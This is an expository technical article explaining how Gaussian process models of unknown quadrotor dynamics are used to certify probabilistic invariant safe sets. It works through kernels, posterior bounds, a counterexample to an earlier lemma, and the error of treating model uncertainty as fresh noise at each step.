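# Safety guarantees for robot controllers built on Gaussian process models: probabilistic invariance

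## Background: unknown dynamics, safe sets and invariance

A robot controller is a rule that turns measurements of a robot's motion into commands for its motors. A safety guarantee for such a controller is a proof that the robot will stay inside a region its designer allows, either with certainty or with a stated probability. The proof requires equations of motion, which are never fully known for a real robot. One remedy is to learn the missing part from recorded motion with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that gives both an estimate and a measure of its uncertainty. In *Controlled Invariant Sets for Gaussian Process State Space Models*, Griffioen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used such a model to build a controller with a probabilistic guarantee, and flew it on a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors.

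### State, input and the forces that the equations omit

The state x is the list of numbers that describes where the robot is and how it is moving. For a quadrotor moving in a plane, Griffioen and colleagues use four: position and velocity along the first axis, then the same along the second, so x = (p₁, v₁, p₂, v₂). The input u is what the controller can set, which in this case is the pair of commanded accelerations u = (a₁, a₂). A computer updates the command at regular instants k = 0, 1, 2, …, and the motion becomes a rule that leads from one instant to the next:

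x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)) + w(k)

The function f, called the dynamics, is the same at every step. The process noise w(k) is a random push, such as a gust, drawn again at each step. A state-feedback controller computes the input from the current state. The simplest kind is linear, u = Lx, where L is a matrix with two rows and four columns.

Basic mechanics gives a first approximation of f. With a step of 0.1 seconds, the velocity v₁ grows by 0.1·a₁ and the position p₁ grows by 0.1·v₁ + 0.005·a₁. But when Griffioen and colleagues fitted a linear model to data from a detailed quadrotor simulator, the coefficient of a₁ in the v₁ update was about 0.06 instead of 0.1, probably because a quadrotor has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways.

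Aerodynamics accounts for much of what remains. Torrente, Kaufmann and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Driven MPC for Quadrotors*, list drag on the rotors and fuselage, lift at high speed, and turbulence where the propellers, their downwash and the fuselage interact, and add that battery voltage changes during flight. A designer can ignore the aerodynamic forces near hover, but wind-tunnel and flight measurements that they cite showed a significant effect already at 5 m/s. *Deep Photonic Reservoir Computer Meets UAV Control* (2026) adds the effects of a nearby floor or ceiling, and the experiments in *Flatness-Preserving Residual Learning for Real-Time Tight Quadrotor Formation Flight* (2026) put one quadrotor directly in the wake of another.

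Most of these forces depend on what the vehicle is doing rather than varying at random, so a learning method can model them. *Temporal Cascading of Planning and Control for Quadrotor MPC* (Reiter, Qin and colleagues, 2025) models them as a polynomial in the velocity and the average squared motor speed, with weights fitted to flight data. The usual approach, described for the whole field in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), is to write the model of f as the sum of a nominal part from physics and a second part from data.

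### Safe sets and input limits as inequalities

The safe set X contains the states that the robot is allowed to be in, and U contains the inputs that its motors can deliver. Griffioen and colleagues write both as lists of linear inequalities:

X = {x : βᵢᵀx ≤ 1 for i = 1, …, nₓ}

U = {u : ζᵢᵀu ≤ 1 for i = 1, …, nᵤ}

Each vector βᵢ or ζᵢ encodes one limit. In the simulation, the positions must stay within ±5 m, the velocities within ±7 m/s and the accelerations within ±5 m/s². The limit p₁ ≤ 5 becomes β = (1/5, 0, 0, 0), and p₁ ≥ −5 becomes β = (−1/5, 0, 0, 0). Eight inequalities describe X and four describe U.

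In this format, the origin always satisfies every inequality with room to spare, so the designer has to place it well inside the allowed region. The set is also convex, meaning that if two states are allowed, so is every state on the line between them. The format can therefore represent the walls around a room but not a pillar in the middle of it.

### Why checking the next step is not enough

Refusing every input whose predicted next state lies outside X is not enough to keep a robot in X, because its momentum may carry it out at a later step. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) gives the example of a robot that approaches a wall at speed v and can brake with at most ū, so it needs a distance of at least v²/(2ū) to stop.

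Suppose the quadrotor is 4 m from the wall and moving towards it at 7 m/s. This state satisfies all eight inequalities. But the quadrotor's limits give it a braking distance of 49/10 = 4.9 m, so even if it brakes as hard as it can, it reaches the wall after 0.8 seconds, still moving at 3 m/s. A check of the next state would pass eight times in a row and fail only at the wall, when no input can prevent the collision.

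The solution is to run the same one-step check on a smaller set. *Invariance Conditions for Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2016) defines a set S as positively invariant if every trajectory that starts in S stays in S. With a fixed controller and no noise, it is enough to verify that each state in S leads to a next state in S, because the same argument then applies at every later step. If S also lies inside X, and the controller's inputs on S lie inside U, a robot that starts in S never breaks a limit. For the rule x(k+1) = 0.5x(k), the interval [−1, 1] is positively invariant, since every step halves the distance to zero. In the braking example, a suitable S excludes the states whose distance to the wall is less than v²/(2ū).

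### Controlled and robust invariance

Positive invariance is defined for a system whose controller is already chosen, whereas controlled invariance requires only that suitable inputs exist. A set is *controlled invariant* if, for each state in it, some input in U keeps the next state in the set. For example, the system x(k+1) = 2x(k) + u(k) with |u| ≤ 1 doubles its distance from zero at each step when u = 0. The interval [−1, 1] is controlled invariant because the input u = −x keeps the state where it is. No larger bounded set is controlled invariant, because from any state with |x| > 1 the distance from zero grows without bound whatever the inputs. From x = 1.1, even the best input, u = −1, leads to 1.2.

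A *robust* invariant set is one that the system, once inside, never leaves under any disturbance within a known bound. For x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + w(k) with |w| ≤ 1, the interval [−2, 2] is robust invariant because |x(k+1)| is at most 0.5·2 + 1 = 2. The interval [−1, 1] is not, because a disturbance of 1 moves the state from 1 to 1.5.

Rungger and Tabuada (2016), in *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems*, combine the two ideas by requiring that some feedback rule keep every trajectory inside the set, whatever the disturbances. Adding a disturbance of up to 0.25 to the doubling system shrinks the largest robust controlled invariant interval from [−1, 1] to [−0.75, 0.75]. If the disturbance can exceed 0.5, no bounded set meets the requirement, because the motor is too weak to undo both the doubling and the push. A tighter bound on what the designer does not know therefore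 gives a larger region in which to operate, which is the practical reason for learning the dynamics.

The classical method for finding the largest such set, which Rungger and Tabuada trace to Bertsekas, starts from X and repeatedly discards the states from which no input leads back into the remaining set. On the undisturbed doubling system with X = [−2, 2], this produces intervals that end at 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and so on. They approach the largest invariant set, [−1, 1], but never reach it, and none of them is invariant. In several dimensions, the computation per round can also grow exponentially with the number of rounds. Rungger and Tabuada give modified versions that stop after finitely many rounds. Fixing the shape of the set in advance and searching only over its size and orientation takes less computation, but may miss part of the largest set.

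### Model uncertainty and process noise

Robust invariance needs a bound on the disturbance. In their robust analysis, Schoellig and colleagues combine model error and outside disturbances in a single term, w. This is harmless in a worst-case argument, but the difference between the two matters in a probabilistic one.

More data can reduce model uncertainty, which is ignorance of one fixed function f, but not process noise, which is new at every step. Sale, Bülte and colleagues (2026), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need for Dynamical Systems?*, explain that the two also behave differently over time. An unknown parameter affects the motion in the same way at every instant, so a small error in it causes a systematic bias that compounds. Suppose each step adds an error of 0.01 m/s to a predicted velocity. If the same unmodelled drag causes the error each time, the prediction is off by 1 m/s after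 100 steps. If the errors are instead independent noise of that typical size, they partly cancel, and the total is typically around 0.1 m/s. Calculations that treat a fixed unknown function as independent noise at each step can therefore be overconfident, and Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019), in *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, warn of this error in common prediction methods.

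More data does not remove every kind of uncertainty about f either. Sale and colleagues distinguish structural uncertainty, which arises when the model has the wrong form or lacks a variable, and which observations cannot resolve within that model. For example, battery voltage affects the quadrotor's motion but is not among the four numbers in x, so its influence looks like drifting noise in a model whose only inputs are x and u.

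Gaussian noise raises a further difficulty because it is unbounded. Very large disturbances are very unlikely but possible, so if the noise can push the state in every direction, no bounded set is robustly invariant. In *Computing Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets*, Gao, Johansson and Xie (2019) give this as one reason to require that the state stay inside the set only with a certain probability.

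### Ellipsoids and Chebyshev's inequality

Arguments about invariance deal in regions, so a probability distribution has to become a region before they can use it. The standard tool is the covariance matrix Σ of a random vector. Its diagonal holds the variance of each entry, and the numbers off the diagonal measure how far two entries rise and fall together. The matching region is an ellipsoid with centre μ and shape matrix S:

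E(μ, S) = {x : (x − μ)ᵀS⁻¹(x − μ) ≤ 1}

The axes of the ellipsoid E(0, S) point along the eigenvectors of S, and the half-length of each axis is the square root of its eigenvalue. Multiplying S by four therefore doubles the ellipsoid's width in every direction. Off-diagonal entries tilt the ellipsoid, which is useful for robots because a negative entry between position and velocity excludes states that are close to a wall and moving towards it. Linear limits are also easy to check. The maximum of βᵀx over E(0, S) is √(βᵀSβ), so the ellipsoid satisfies the limit βᵀx ≤ 1 exactly when βᵀSβ ≤ 1.

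How large must an ellipsoid be to hold a given share of the probability? In one dimension Chebyshev's inequality answers this for any distribution with a finite variance: at least three quarters of the probability lies within two standard deviations of the mean, for example. Chen (2007), in *A New Generalization of Chebyshev Inequality for Random Vectors*, proved a version for n dimensions, and Navarro (2013), in *A simple proof for the multivariate Chebyshev inequality*, found a proof that takes only a few lines. Let Z = (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ), the squared distance from the mean in units of standard deviations. Rescaling x along the axes of Σ turns Z into a sum of n squares, each with mean 1, so the mean of Z is n. Markov's inequality says that a nonnegative quantity with mean n reaches a level ε with probability at most n/ε. Setting ε = n/(1−p) makes that probability at most 1−p, and therefore

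Pr(x ∈ E(μ, nΣ/(1−p))) ≥ p

In words, the ellipsoid with shape matrix nΣ/(1−p) around the mean holds probability at least p.

The ellipsoid is a better choice than a ball. In Chen's example with two correlated variables, the disc required by the older inequality has 2.7 times the area of the ellipse. Yet the bound is still loose for well-behaved distributions. Navarro computes a two-dimensional case where the bound guarantees that the ellipse contains at least 75% of the probability, but for a Gaussian it contains 98.2%. The gap widens at high confidence. For a state with four entries and p = 0.99, the shape matrix is 400Σ, so the ellipsoid reaches 20 standard deviations along each axis, where a Gaussian would need about 3.6. In exchange, the designer doesn't have to assume anything about the shape of the distribution. This is useful here because a state that starts with a Gaussian distribution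 generally stops being Gaussian after one pass through a nonlinear f.

### Linear matrix inequalities and semidefinite programs

A linear matrix inequality (LMI) requires a symmetric matrix M, whose entries depend linearly on the unknowns, to be positive semidefinite, meaning zᵀMz ≥ 0 for every vector z. A semidefinite program (SDP) is a convex optimization problem whose constraints are LMIs. Standard solvers handle small SDPs reliably.

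Reliability depends on the accuracy the user requests. *Clarabel* (2024) reports benchmarks on SDPLIB, a standard collection of test problems, in which the solver of that name and its commercial rival Mosek each failed on 1.7% of problems at low accuracy, but on 10.2% and 57.6% respectively at full accuracy. A failed run leaves the designer with no controller rather than an unsafe one, and anyone can check a matrix the solver returns by computing its eigenvalues. Problem size has been the larger obstacle. *A Survey of Recent Scalability Improvements for Semidefinite Programming* (Majumdar, Hall and Ahmadi, 2019) calls scalability historically a major challenge for the method in control and robotics. Size is hardly a problem for the planar quadrotor, since the shape matrix of an ellipsoid in four dimensions has only ten independent entries.

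## How a Gaussian process represents unknown dynamics

Proving robust invariance requires a rule that predicts the next state and a bound on the rule's error. A Gaussian process state-space model (GPSSM), in which a Gaussian process represents the unknown part of the dynamics, can provide both. Griffioen and colleagues build theirs from a linear first guess at the dynamics, one kernel for each state coordinate, and recorded transitions.

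### The prior: a linear guess and a kernel

A Gaussian process (GP) assigns a random value to every point of a space so that the values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian. Two functions specify it completely. The mean function gives the expected value at each point, and the kernel gives the covariance between the values at any two points. In a dynamics model, each point z = (x, u) consists of a state x and an input u, and the value is one coordinate of the next state.

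For coordinate i, Griffioen and colleagues use the mean function

mᵢ(z) = Aᵢx + Bᵢu

where Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the i-th rows of two matrices A and B. The GP then only has to represent the departure from this linear guess. Where no physical model exists, Frigola, Lindsten and colleagues (2013), in *Bayesian Inference and Learning in Gaussian Process State-Space Models with Particle MCMC*, suggest m(x) = x, under which the state stays where it is.

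The most common kernel is the squared exponential:

k(z, z′) = κ exp(−Σⱼ (zⱼ − z′ⱼ)² / (2ℓⱼ²))

The prior variance κ sets how far the next state typically departs from the linear guess, and each length scale ℓⱼ sets how quickly that departure can change along one direction. The departures at two points have a correlation of 0.61 when the points are one length scale apart and 0.01 when they are three length scales apart.

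This kernel restricts the dynamics very little. Umlauft and Hirche (2020), in *Learning Stochastically Stable Gaussian Process State-Space Models*, note that with enough data it can approximate any continuous function to any desired accuracy. In *Variational Gaussian Process State-Space Models*, Frigola, Chen and Rasmussen (2014) sampled four systems from a single GP prior. One behaved almost like a linear system without oscillations, while another seemed to settle into a repeating cycle.

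The squared exponential kernel is *stationary*, meaning that it depends only on the difference between z and z′. Griffioen, Devonport and Arcak (2023), in *Probabilistic Invariance for Gaussian Process State Space Models*, list five other stationary kernels: the constant, Matérn, exponential, γ-exponential and rational quadratic. The kernels differ mainly in how rough the functions they describe are. For each of these kernels, the prior variance k(z, z) is the same number κ at every point z. This is not true of the linear kernel k(x, x′) = xx′, whose variance x² grows without limit.

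A state with four coordinates needs four GPs, each with its own κ and length scales. Griffioen and colleagues treat the GPs as independent, which Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*, describe as the most common choice. Failenschmid, Vogelsmeier and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Nonlinear Dynamics*, instead multiply a single kernel by a matrix of covariances between the coordinates. Zheng, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Inference for Heterogeneous Multi-Output GP State-Space Models with Arbitrary Moment Matching*, object that such a construction forces all coordinates to share the same inputs and length scales, although an aircraft's aerodynamic coefficients may depend on different variables. Their kernel lets each output have its own inputs and length scales.

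### From recorded transitions to an estimate

The training data are N recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an input and the state that followed. They need not come from a single trajectory. For each transition and coordinate, the residual is the recorded next state minus the linear guess. Let r be the list of the N residuals for one coordinate, and σ² the variance of the process noise in that coordinate.

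Under the model, the unknown departure at a new point z and the N residuals are jointly Gaussian. Fixing some entries of a Gaussian vector leaves the others Gaussian, and a standard formula gives their new mean and variance. Here it yields

μ̂(z) = k(z)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹r

ξ(z) = κ − k(z)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k(z)

The vector k(z) holds the covariances between the new point and each data point, K is the N × N matrix of covariances among the data points, and I is the identity matrix. The first formula gives the correction to the linear guess, so the posterior mean of the next state is Aᵢx + Bᵢu + μ̂(z). The second gives the posterior variance.

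The correction μ̂(z) is a weighted sum of N kernel curves, one centred on each data point, with the entries of α = (K + σ²I)⁻¹r as weights. The posterior variance depends only on where the data points lie, not on the residuals, and with fixed κ, ℓ and σ² an additional point can never increase it.

### An example with two data points

Suppose a system has one coordinate, no input and the linear guess 0.9x, with κ = 0.04, ℓ = 1 and σ² = 0.01. The data consist of two transitions, from 0 to 0.15 and from 1 to 0.80. The linear guesses for the next states are 0 and 0.90, so the residuals are +0.15 and −0.10.

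With the first data point alone, the correction at x = 0 would be 0.04/(0.04 + 0.01) = 0.8 times the residual, or 0.12, because the model attributes a fifth of the residual's variance to noise. The second data point then matters too. The covariance between the departures at 0 and 1 is 0.04·e^(−1/2) = 0.0243, so the negative residual at 1 pulls down the estimate at 0. The weights come out as α = (5.19, −4.52), and the correction at 0 is

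0.04·5.19 − 0.0243·4.52 = 0.098

The same formulas give the values at other points:

| x | Correction μ̂(x) | Posterior variance ξ(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.098 | 0.0074 |
| 0.5 | 0.024 | 0.0064 |
| 1 | −0.055 | 0.0074 |
| 3 | −0.022 | 0.0393 |

At x = 3, two length scales from the nearest data point, the variance is almost back to its prior value of 0.04. Further out, the correction fades to zero, leaving the linear guess with its full prior uncertainty.

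### Choosing the hyperparameters

The hyperparameters κ, ℓ and σ² are themselves unknown, as are the matrices A and B. Griffioen and colleagues choose them by maximizing the marginal likelihood, which is the probability density of the observed data after averaging over all functions that the GP allows. For one coordinate its logarithm is

log p(r) = −½ rᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹r − ½ log det(K + σ²I) − (N/2) log 2π

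The first term penalizes hyperparameters under which the residuals would be improbably large. The second penalizes those that spread probability over too many possible data sets, which prevents the fit from making κ very large.

This function can have several peaks. Umlauft and Hirche warn that one cannot expect to find the highest peak in practice, and they follow the convention that every local maximum is a valid interpretation of the data. That may be acceptable for prediction, but it makes a safety guarantee depend on which peak the search reaches.

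Even without several peaks, scarce data can leave the hyperparameters uncertain. In the two-point example, shortening the length scale from 1 to 0.3 makes the observed residuals only 1.17 times as likely, so the data hardly distinguish between the two values. Yet at x = 0.5, halfway between the data points, the posterior variance is 0.0064 with the longer length scale and 0.036 with the shorter one. The variance formula does not include this uncertainty because it treats A, B and the chosen hyperparameters as exact.

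The quadrotor models are at the opposite extreme. For the simulated quadrotor, Griffioen and colleagues report length scales between about 2,200 and 9,600, in a space where no two allowed combinations of state and input are more than 28 units apart. (Their printed kernel lacks the minus sign in the exponent, evidently a misprint.) The corrections at any two allowed points therefore have a correlation above 0.999. For the real quadrotor, the correlation is above 0.99. In effect, both GPs add a constant offset to a linear model, and nearly everything that the fit captured about the motion is in A and B.

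### Hidden states and measured states

The term GPSSM comes from machine learning, where it usually refers to a harder problem in which the state x is hidden. Instruments record a related quantity y = g(x) plus measurement noise, as when an ecologist infers the sizes of two animal populations from the number of pelts sold. *Gaussian Process Modeling of Time Series* (2026) divides the problem into learning the transition function with its hyperparameters and estimating the hidden states. Each task would be easier if the other were already done. Frigola and colleagues observed in 2013 that if the state trajectory is known, the remaining task is analogous to ordinary GP regression. When the trajectory is unknown, *Free-Form Variational Inference for Gaussian Process State-Space Models* (Fan, Bonilla and colleagues, 2023) attributes the difficulty to the large number of hidden variables and their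 strong dependence over time.

Early methods searched for the single most probable state trajectory, which risks overfitting when the state has many dimensions and the data leave it uncertain. Frigola and colleagues' 2013 method instead sampled many plausible trajectories and averaged over the transition function. This kept the full flexibility of the GP, but each prediction took more computation as the recording got longer. Their 2014 method removed that dependence by summarizing the function by its values at a limited number of points. *Computationally Efficient Bayesian Learning of Gaussian Process State Space Models* (Svensson, Solin and colleagues, 2015) used a finite set of basis functions derived from the kernel.

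More recent work makes these methods more accurate, more reliable or faster. Fan and colleagues dropped simplifying assumptions about the shape of the posterior distribution and learned more accurate models on six real data sets. Failenschmid and colleagues found that Svensson and colleagues' sampling method explored the hyperparameters very slowly. In one test, its samples of the prior variance were equivalent to only about 7 independent samples, compared with 291 for Failenschmid and colleagues' own sampler. Zheng and colleagues update the model during operation, and tested their method on data from a real quadrotor and other systems. They report matching the accuracy of the best offline methods in a hundredth of the running time. *Identifying Latent Neural Dynamics with Recognition-Parametrised Gaussian Process Dynamical Systems* (2026) applies Gaussian process dynamical systems to brain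 activity.

When the states are hidden and both f and g are unknown, many pairs of functions fit the same measurements, no matter how much data is collected. For example, Failenschmid and colleagues note that shifting all hidden states by a constant leaves the measurements unchanged if f and g are adjusted to match. Most researchers therefore assume a known or simple g.

Work in control usually assumes that sensors measure the whole state, so learning f reduces to the regression described above. *Safe Learning Control for Gaussian Process Models*, Umlauft's 2020 thesis, cites a comparison from around 2000 in which GPs modelled nonlinear systems about as well as neural networks, and better when data were few. It also describes PILCO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that used a GP model to swing up a double pendulum after less than 100 seconds of experience. Griffioen and colleagues cite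 the hidden-state literature for the name and the model, but their method assumes that the whole state is measured. In their flight test, a motion capture system recorded the quadrotor's position and velocity.

The assumption of a measured state requires the measurements to be exact. In the training data of Griffioen and colleagues, noise enters only the next state. This is consistent if all of it is process noise, such as a gust that moves the vehicle, because the recorded state is then the true one. A sensor error, however, also corrupts the starting state of the following transition. Umlauft calls it unrealistic to assume noise on the next state but not on the current one. When A is close to the identity matrix, as it is for the quadrotor, a sensor error of variance s² adds roughly 2s² to the variance of the residuals. The fit treats this added variance as process noise, which is conservative.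 But the controller also acts on the incorrect measurement, and the model omits that effect.

### Linear part, correction, uncertainty and noise

With the GPs fitted, the equation of motion becomes

x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) + μ̂(z(k)) + ḡ(z(k)) + w(k)

The first two terms are the linear guess. The vector μ̂ contains the corrections for all n coordinates and is a known, computable function. The term ḡ is the gap between the true dynamics and the estimate. Given the data, its value at any fixed point z is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Σ(z), a diagonal matrix of the posterior variances ξᵢ(z). Its values at successive steps are correlated because the true dynamics are one fixed function. The last term, w, is process noise, which is Gaussian with a diagonal covariance matrix Q.

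Standard tools for linear systems apply to the first two terms. The other three need bounds that hold at every state and input. For the noise, the bound is Q. For ḡ, Griffioen and colleagues use the fact that data can only reduce the variance, so Σ(z) never exceeds K̄, the diagonal matrix of prior variances κ₁, …, κₙ. This bound is safe but leaves out the reduction in variance from the data. At x = 0 in the two-point example, it replaces a variance of 0.0074 with 0.04.

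The matrix K̄ also depends on the assumption that the coordinates are independent, which is false for mechanical systems. An unmodelled acceleration changes both the velocity and the position within the same step, so the two errors occur together. When two errors are correlated, the diagonal matrix of their variances no longer bounds their joint covariance, because some combination of the two has a larger variance than the matrix implies. Doubling both variances always restores the bound for a pair of errors, but makes it looser.

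### A bound on the correction

That leaves μ̂. Griffioen and colleagues prove that its squared length is never greater than

φ = Σᵢ κᵢ rᵢᵀ(Kᵢ + σᵢ²I)⁻¹rᵢ

where the sum runs over the coordinates. The proof takes two steps. Write M for Kᵢ + σᵢ²I, so that the correction in one coordinate is k(z)ᵀM⁻¹r. Since M is positive definite, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

(k(z)ᵀM⁻¹r)² ≤ (k(z)ᵀM⁻¹k(z)) · (rᵀM⁻¹r)

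The first factor on the right is the term subtracted from κ in the posterior variance, κ − k(z)ᵀM⁻¹k(z). A variance cannot be negative, so this factor is at most κ. Summing over the coordinates gives φ.

The argument uses stationarity only in the last step, to make κ the same at every point. Any kernel with bounded prior variance would also work. The bound holds with certainty because it concerns the estimate, not the true dynamics. ḡ contains all the uncertainty about how far the two differ.

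In the two-point example, rᵀM⁻¹r = 1.231, so φ = 0.04·1.231 = 0.049, and the correction is at most √0.049 = 0.222 in size. Its actual maximum is about 0.125, near x = −0.5. The bound is less than twice that maximum here, but it becomes looser as data accumulate. With fixed hyperparameters, every new transition either raises φ or leaves it unchanged. If a third transition again starts at 0 and ends at 0.15, the posterior variance at 0 falls from 0.0074 to 0.0042, but the bound on the correction rises from 0.222 to 0.235.

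If the residuals follow the model, rᵀM⁻¹r averages N, for the same reason that the squared distance in the multivariate Chebyshev inequality averages n. The bound for one coordinate is then typically about √N prior standard deviations. For the 550 transitions of the quadrotor simulation, that would be about 23 standard deviations, whereas a Gaussian value at any given point hardly ever exceeds four. More flight data would therefore weaken the guarantee unless the new fit also lowered κ.

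Using K in place of M in the same inequality removes part of this slack. It bounds the squared correction by κ·αᵀKα, which leaves out the part of the residuals that the model attributes to noise. In the example, this lowers the limit from 0.222 to 0.174.

### Why the earlier bound fails

The 2023 paper by Griffioen and colleagues has a similar model, except that the GP depends on the state alone, and a different bound on the correction. Its Lemma 2 starts from a true statement: with a stationary kernel, no entry of k(z) is greater than κ. It then replaces every entry by κ and concludes that the squared correction in each coordinate is at most

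(κ·(α₁ + α₂ + … + α_N))²

This would be correct if all the weights had the same sign. But if a weight is negative, raising the kernel value it multiplies lowers the sum, so the result may not be an upper bound.

The two-point example is a counterexample to the lemma. It comes from neither paper, but its arithmetic can be checked by hand. The weights 5.19 and −4.52 add up to 0.673, so the lemma limits the correction to 0.04·0.673 = 0.027. The actual correction at x = 0 is 0.098, more than three times as large. With residuals of +0.10 and −0.10, the weights add up to zero, so the lemma implies that the correction is zero everywhere, but it is 0.061 at x = 0.

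Weights of mixed sign are normal in practice. A well-fitted linear guess leaves residuals on both sides of zero, and the weights can differ in sign even when the residuals do not. For example, residuals of 0.15 and 0.05 at the same two points also produce one positive and one negative weight. Both invariance theorems in the 2023 paper depend on the lemma, so the ellipsoids they certify can be too small. The bound φ in the 2024 paper corrects the error because it relies on the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which holds whatever the signs of the weights.

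## One fixed function or new noise at every step

The posterior variance describes the size of the model error ḡ at one point. A guarantee over many steps also depends on how the errors at successive points are related. If the estimate is too low at some state, it is too low each time the robot returns there, and usually at neighbouring states as well. A common shortcut, the *independence assumption*, instead treats ḡ as if it were drawn afresh at every step, like process noise.

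### The covariance of a whole trajectory

The posterior covariance of a GP at two points z and z′ is

c(z, z′) = k(z, z′) − k(z)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k(z′)

When z = z′, this is the posterior variance ξ(z). For a system with one coordinate and process noise of variance q, Hewing and colleagues describe a predicted trajectory by a Gaussian vector. Its means are the GP's one-step predictions, and its covariance matrix C has the entries

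Cᵢᵢ = ξ(z(i)) + q

Cᵢⱼ = c(z(i), z(j)) for i ≠ j

When the state has several coordinates, each entry of the covariance matrix becomes a block, and the independence assumption sets every off-diagonal block to zero. The full description is only implicit, because each state is both the outcome of one step and the input to the next. The distribution of a trajectory is generally not Gaussian and has no closed-form expression.

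The deleted entries can be large. In the two-point example, the model moves the state from 3 to about 2.7. The errors at 3 and 2.7 have a correlation of 0.96, which the assumption replaces with zero.

Two steps are enough to see the effect. Let x(k+1) = a·x(k) + e(k) + w(k), where the model errors e(0) and e(1) each have variance ξ and their covariance is c. From a known start, the variance of x(2) is

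a²(ξ + q) + (ξ + q) + 2ac

The assumption removes the last term. When a = 0.95, ξ = q = 1 and the error is constant (so c = 1), removing it lowers the variance from 5.7 to 3.8.

The mistake is easy to miss because the usual calculation, which averages the one-step prediction over the distribution of the current state, looks like ordinary probability. This calculation is valid for a *Markov* model, in which the current state contains everything relevant to the next one. Here the path so far also matters, because it contains information about f. Beckers and Hirche (2020) show in *Prediction with Approximated Gaussian Process Dynamical Models* that an exact prediction uses past states as extra training data. For example, if a trajectory without process noise returns to a state it has visited before, its next state must be the same as last time, but a model that redraws the error gives a different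 one.

More accurate averaging does not help. Moment matching, the most common method, replaces each state's distribution with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance. Numerical integration can represent distributions with several peaks, but both methods usually start from the same Markov formula.

### Four scalar systems

Hewing and colleagues illustrate the error with four systems whose uncertain element θ is Gaussian. Each imitates a GP with a particular kernel.

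| System | Equation | θ drawn | Kernel imitated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant offset | x(k+1) = 0.95x(k) + θ + w(k) | Once | Squared exponential, ℓ = 10 |
| Additive noise | x(k+1) = 0.95x(k) + θ(k) + w(k) | Every step | Squared exponential, ℓ = 0.1 |
| Uncertain gain | x(k+1) = (0.95 + θ)x(k) + w(k) | Once | Linear |
| Multiplicative noise | x(k+1) = (0.95 + θ(k))x(k) | Every step | Linear times squared exponential, ℓ = 0.1 |

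The two GPs with an offset have the same mean and variance at any single point, and so do the two with a gain. A method that uses the independence assumption therefore gives the same result for both GPs in each pair. But in 20,000 simulated trajectories of each system, the spread was much larger when θ stayed fixed.

For the constant offset, the size of the error can be worked out by hand. Write a for 0.95. A persistent θ moves the point where the state settles to θ/(1−a), which contributes 1/(1−a)² times the variance of θ. If θ is redrawn, each draw fades by a factor of a per step, and the contributions add up to 1 + a² + a⁴ + … = 1/(1−a²) times the variance. The ratio of the two is

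(1 + a)/(1 − a) = 1.95/0.05 = 39

If θ and w both have variance 1, the long-run variance of the state is about 410 (400 + 10.3) when the offset is persistent and 20.5 when it is redrawn at every step. A two-standard-deviation interval computed from the smaller variance is ±9.1. This interval contains the state with a probability of about 95% if the offset is redrawn, but about 35% if it persists.

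The error builds up over time. The two variances are equal after one step, but a persistent θ contributes twice as much variance as a redrawn one after two steps, and almost ten times as much after ten.

The ratio also depends on the controller, which determines a. At a = 0.5 the ratio is only 3, and at a = 0, where the controller cancels the whole deviation in one step, it is 1. If a is negative, the state overshoots at every step and a persistent offset partly cancels itself, so the assumption overestimates the variance. Correcting the assumption with one fixed multiplier is therefore unsafe, although it can be expected to underestimate the variance when the controller is smooth and the time steps are short.

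An uncertain gain can do more damage than an uncertain offset because it can determine whether the system is stable. Suppose θ has a standard deviation of 0.1. If it is redrawn at every step, the mean square of the state is multiplied by 0.95² + 0.1² = 0.9125 per step, apart from the added noise, so the variance stays bounded. If θ is fixed, there is a 31% probability that the gain is greater than 1 and the state grows without limit. A designer using the redrawn model would certify a controller that fails on almost a third of the systems they consider possible.

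### Shorter time steps increase the error

Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart (2022), in *The Past Does Matter*, found the same problem in continuous time. Their simplest example is dx/dt = −λx + B, where the rate λ is known and B is an unknown constant with variance β. The state settles at B/λ, so its long-run variance is β/λ². A computer simulates such a system in steps of length h, for instance by Euler's method, which adds h times the current rate of change. Under the independence assumption, the simulated variance settles at

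(β/λ²) · λh/(2 − λh)

Each Euler step multiplies the state by 1 − λh, so this is the constant-offset system again with a = 1 − λh. The predicted variance is too small by a factor of 39 at λh = 0.05, and by a factor of 399 with a step ten times shorter. Numerical methods normally become more accurate as the step shrinks, but the uncertainty this one predicts shrinks toward zero.

Replacing Euler's method with the exact solution over each step does not remove the error, so the result also applies to a GPSSM learned at a fixed time step. Running a robot's controller twice as fast does not change the unmodelled drag, but it would roughly halve the long-run variance predicted by assuming new noise at every step. Ridderbusch and colleagues add that a higher sampling rate usually brings more data, which reduces the model uncertainty and may partly hide the problem.

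### Predicting with one function per trajectory

The remedy closest to the definition is to draw a function from the GP, simulate a trajectory with it, and repeat. A complete function has infinitely many values, however, and drawing them on a fine grid becomes too expensive in several dimensions. *Trajectory sampling* draws only the values that the trajectory needs:

1. Draw x(1) from the GP's prediction at x(0).
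2. Add the transition from x(0) to x(1) to the training data, for this trajectory only.
3. Draw x(2) from the updated GP, and continue in the same way.

This method does not approximate the GP, so Hewing and colleagues use it as the ground truth for other methods. Its computing time grows with the cube of the number of steps, so a trajectory twice as long takes about eight times as long to compute.

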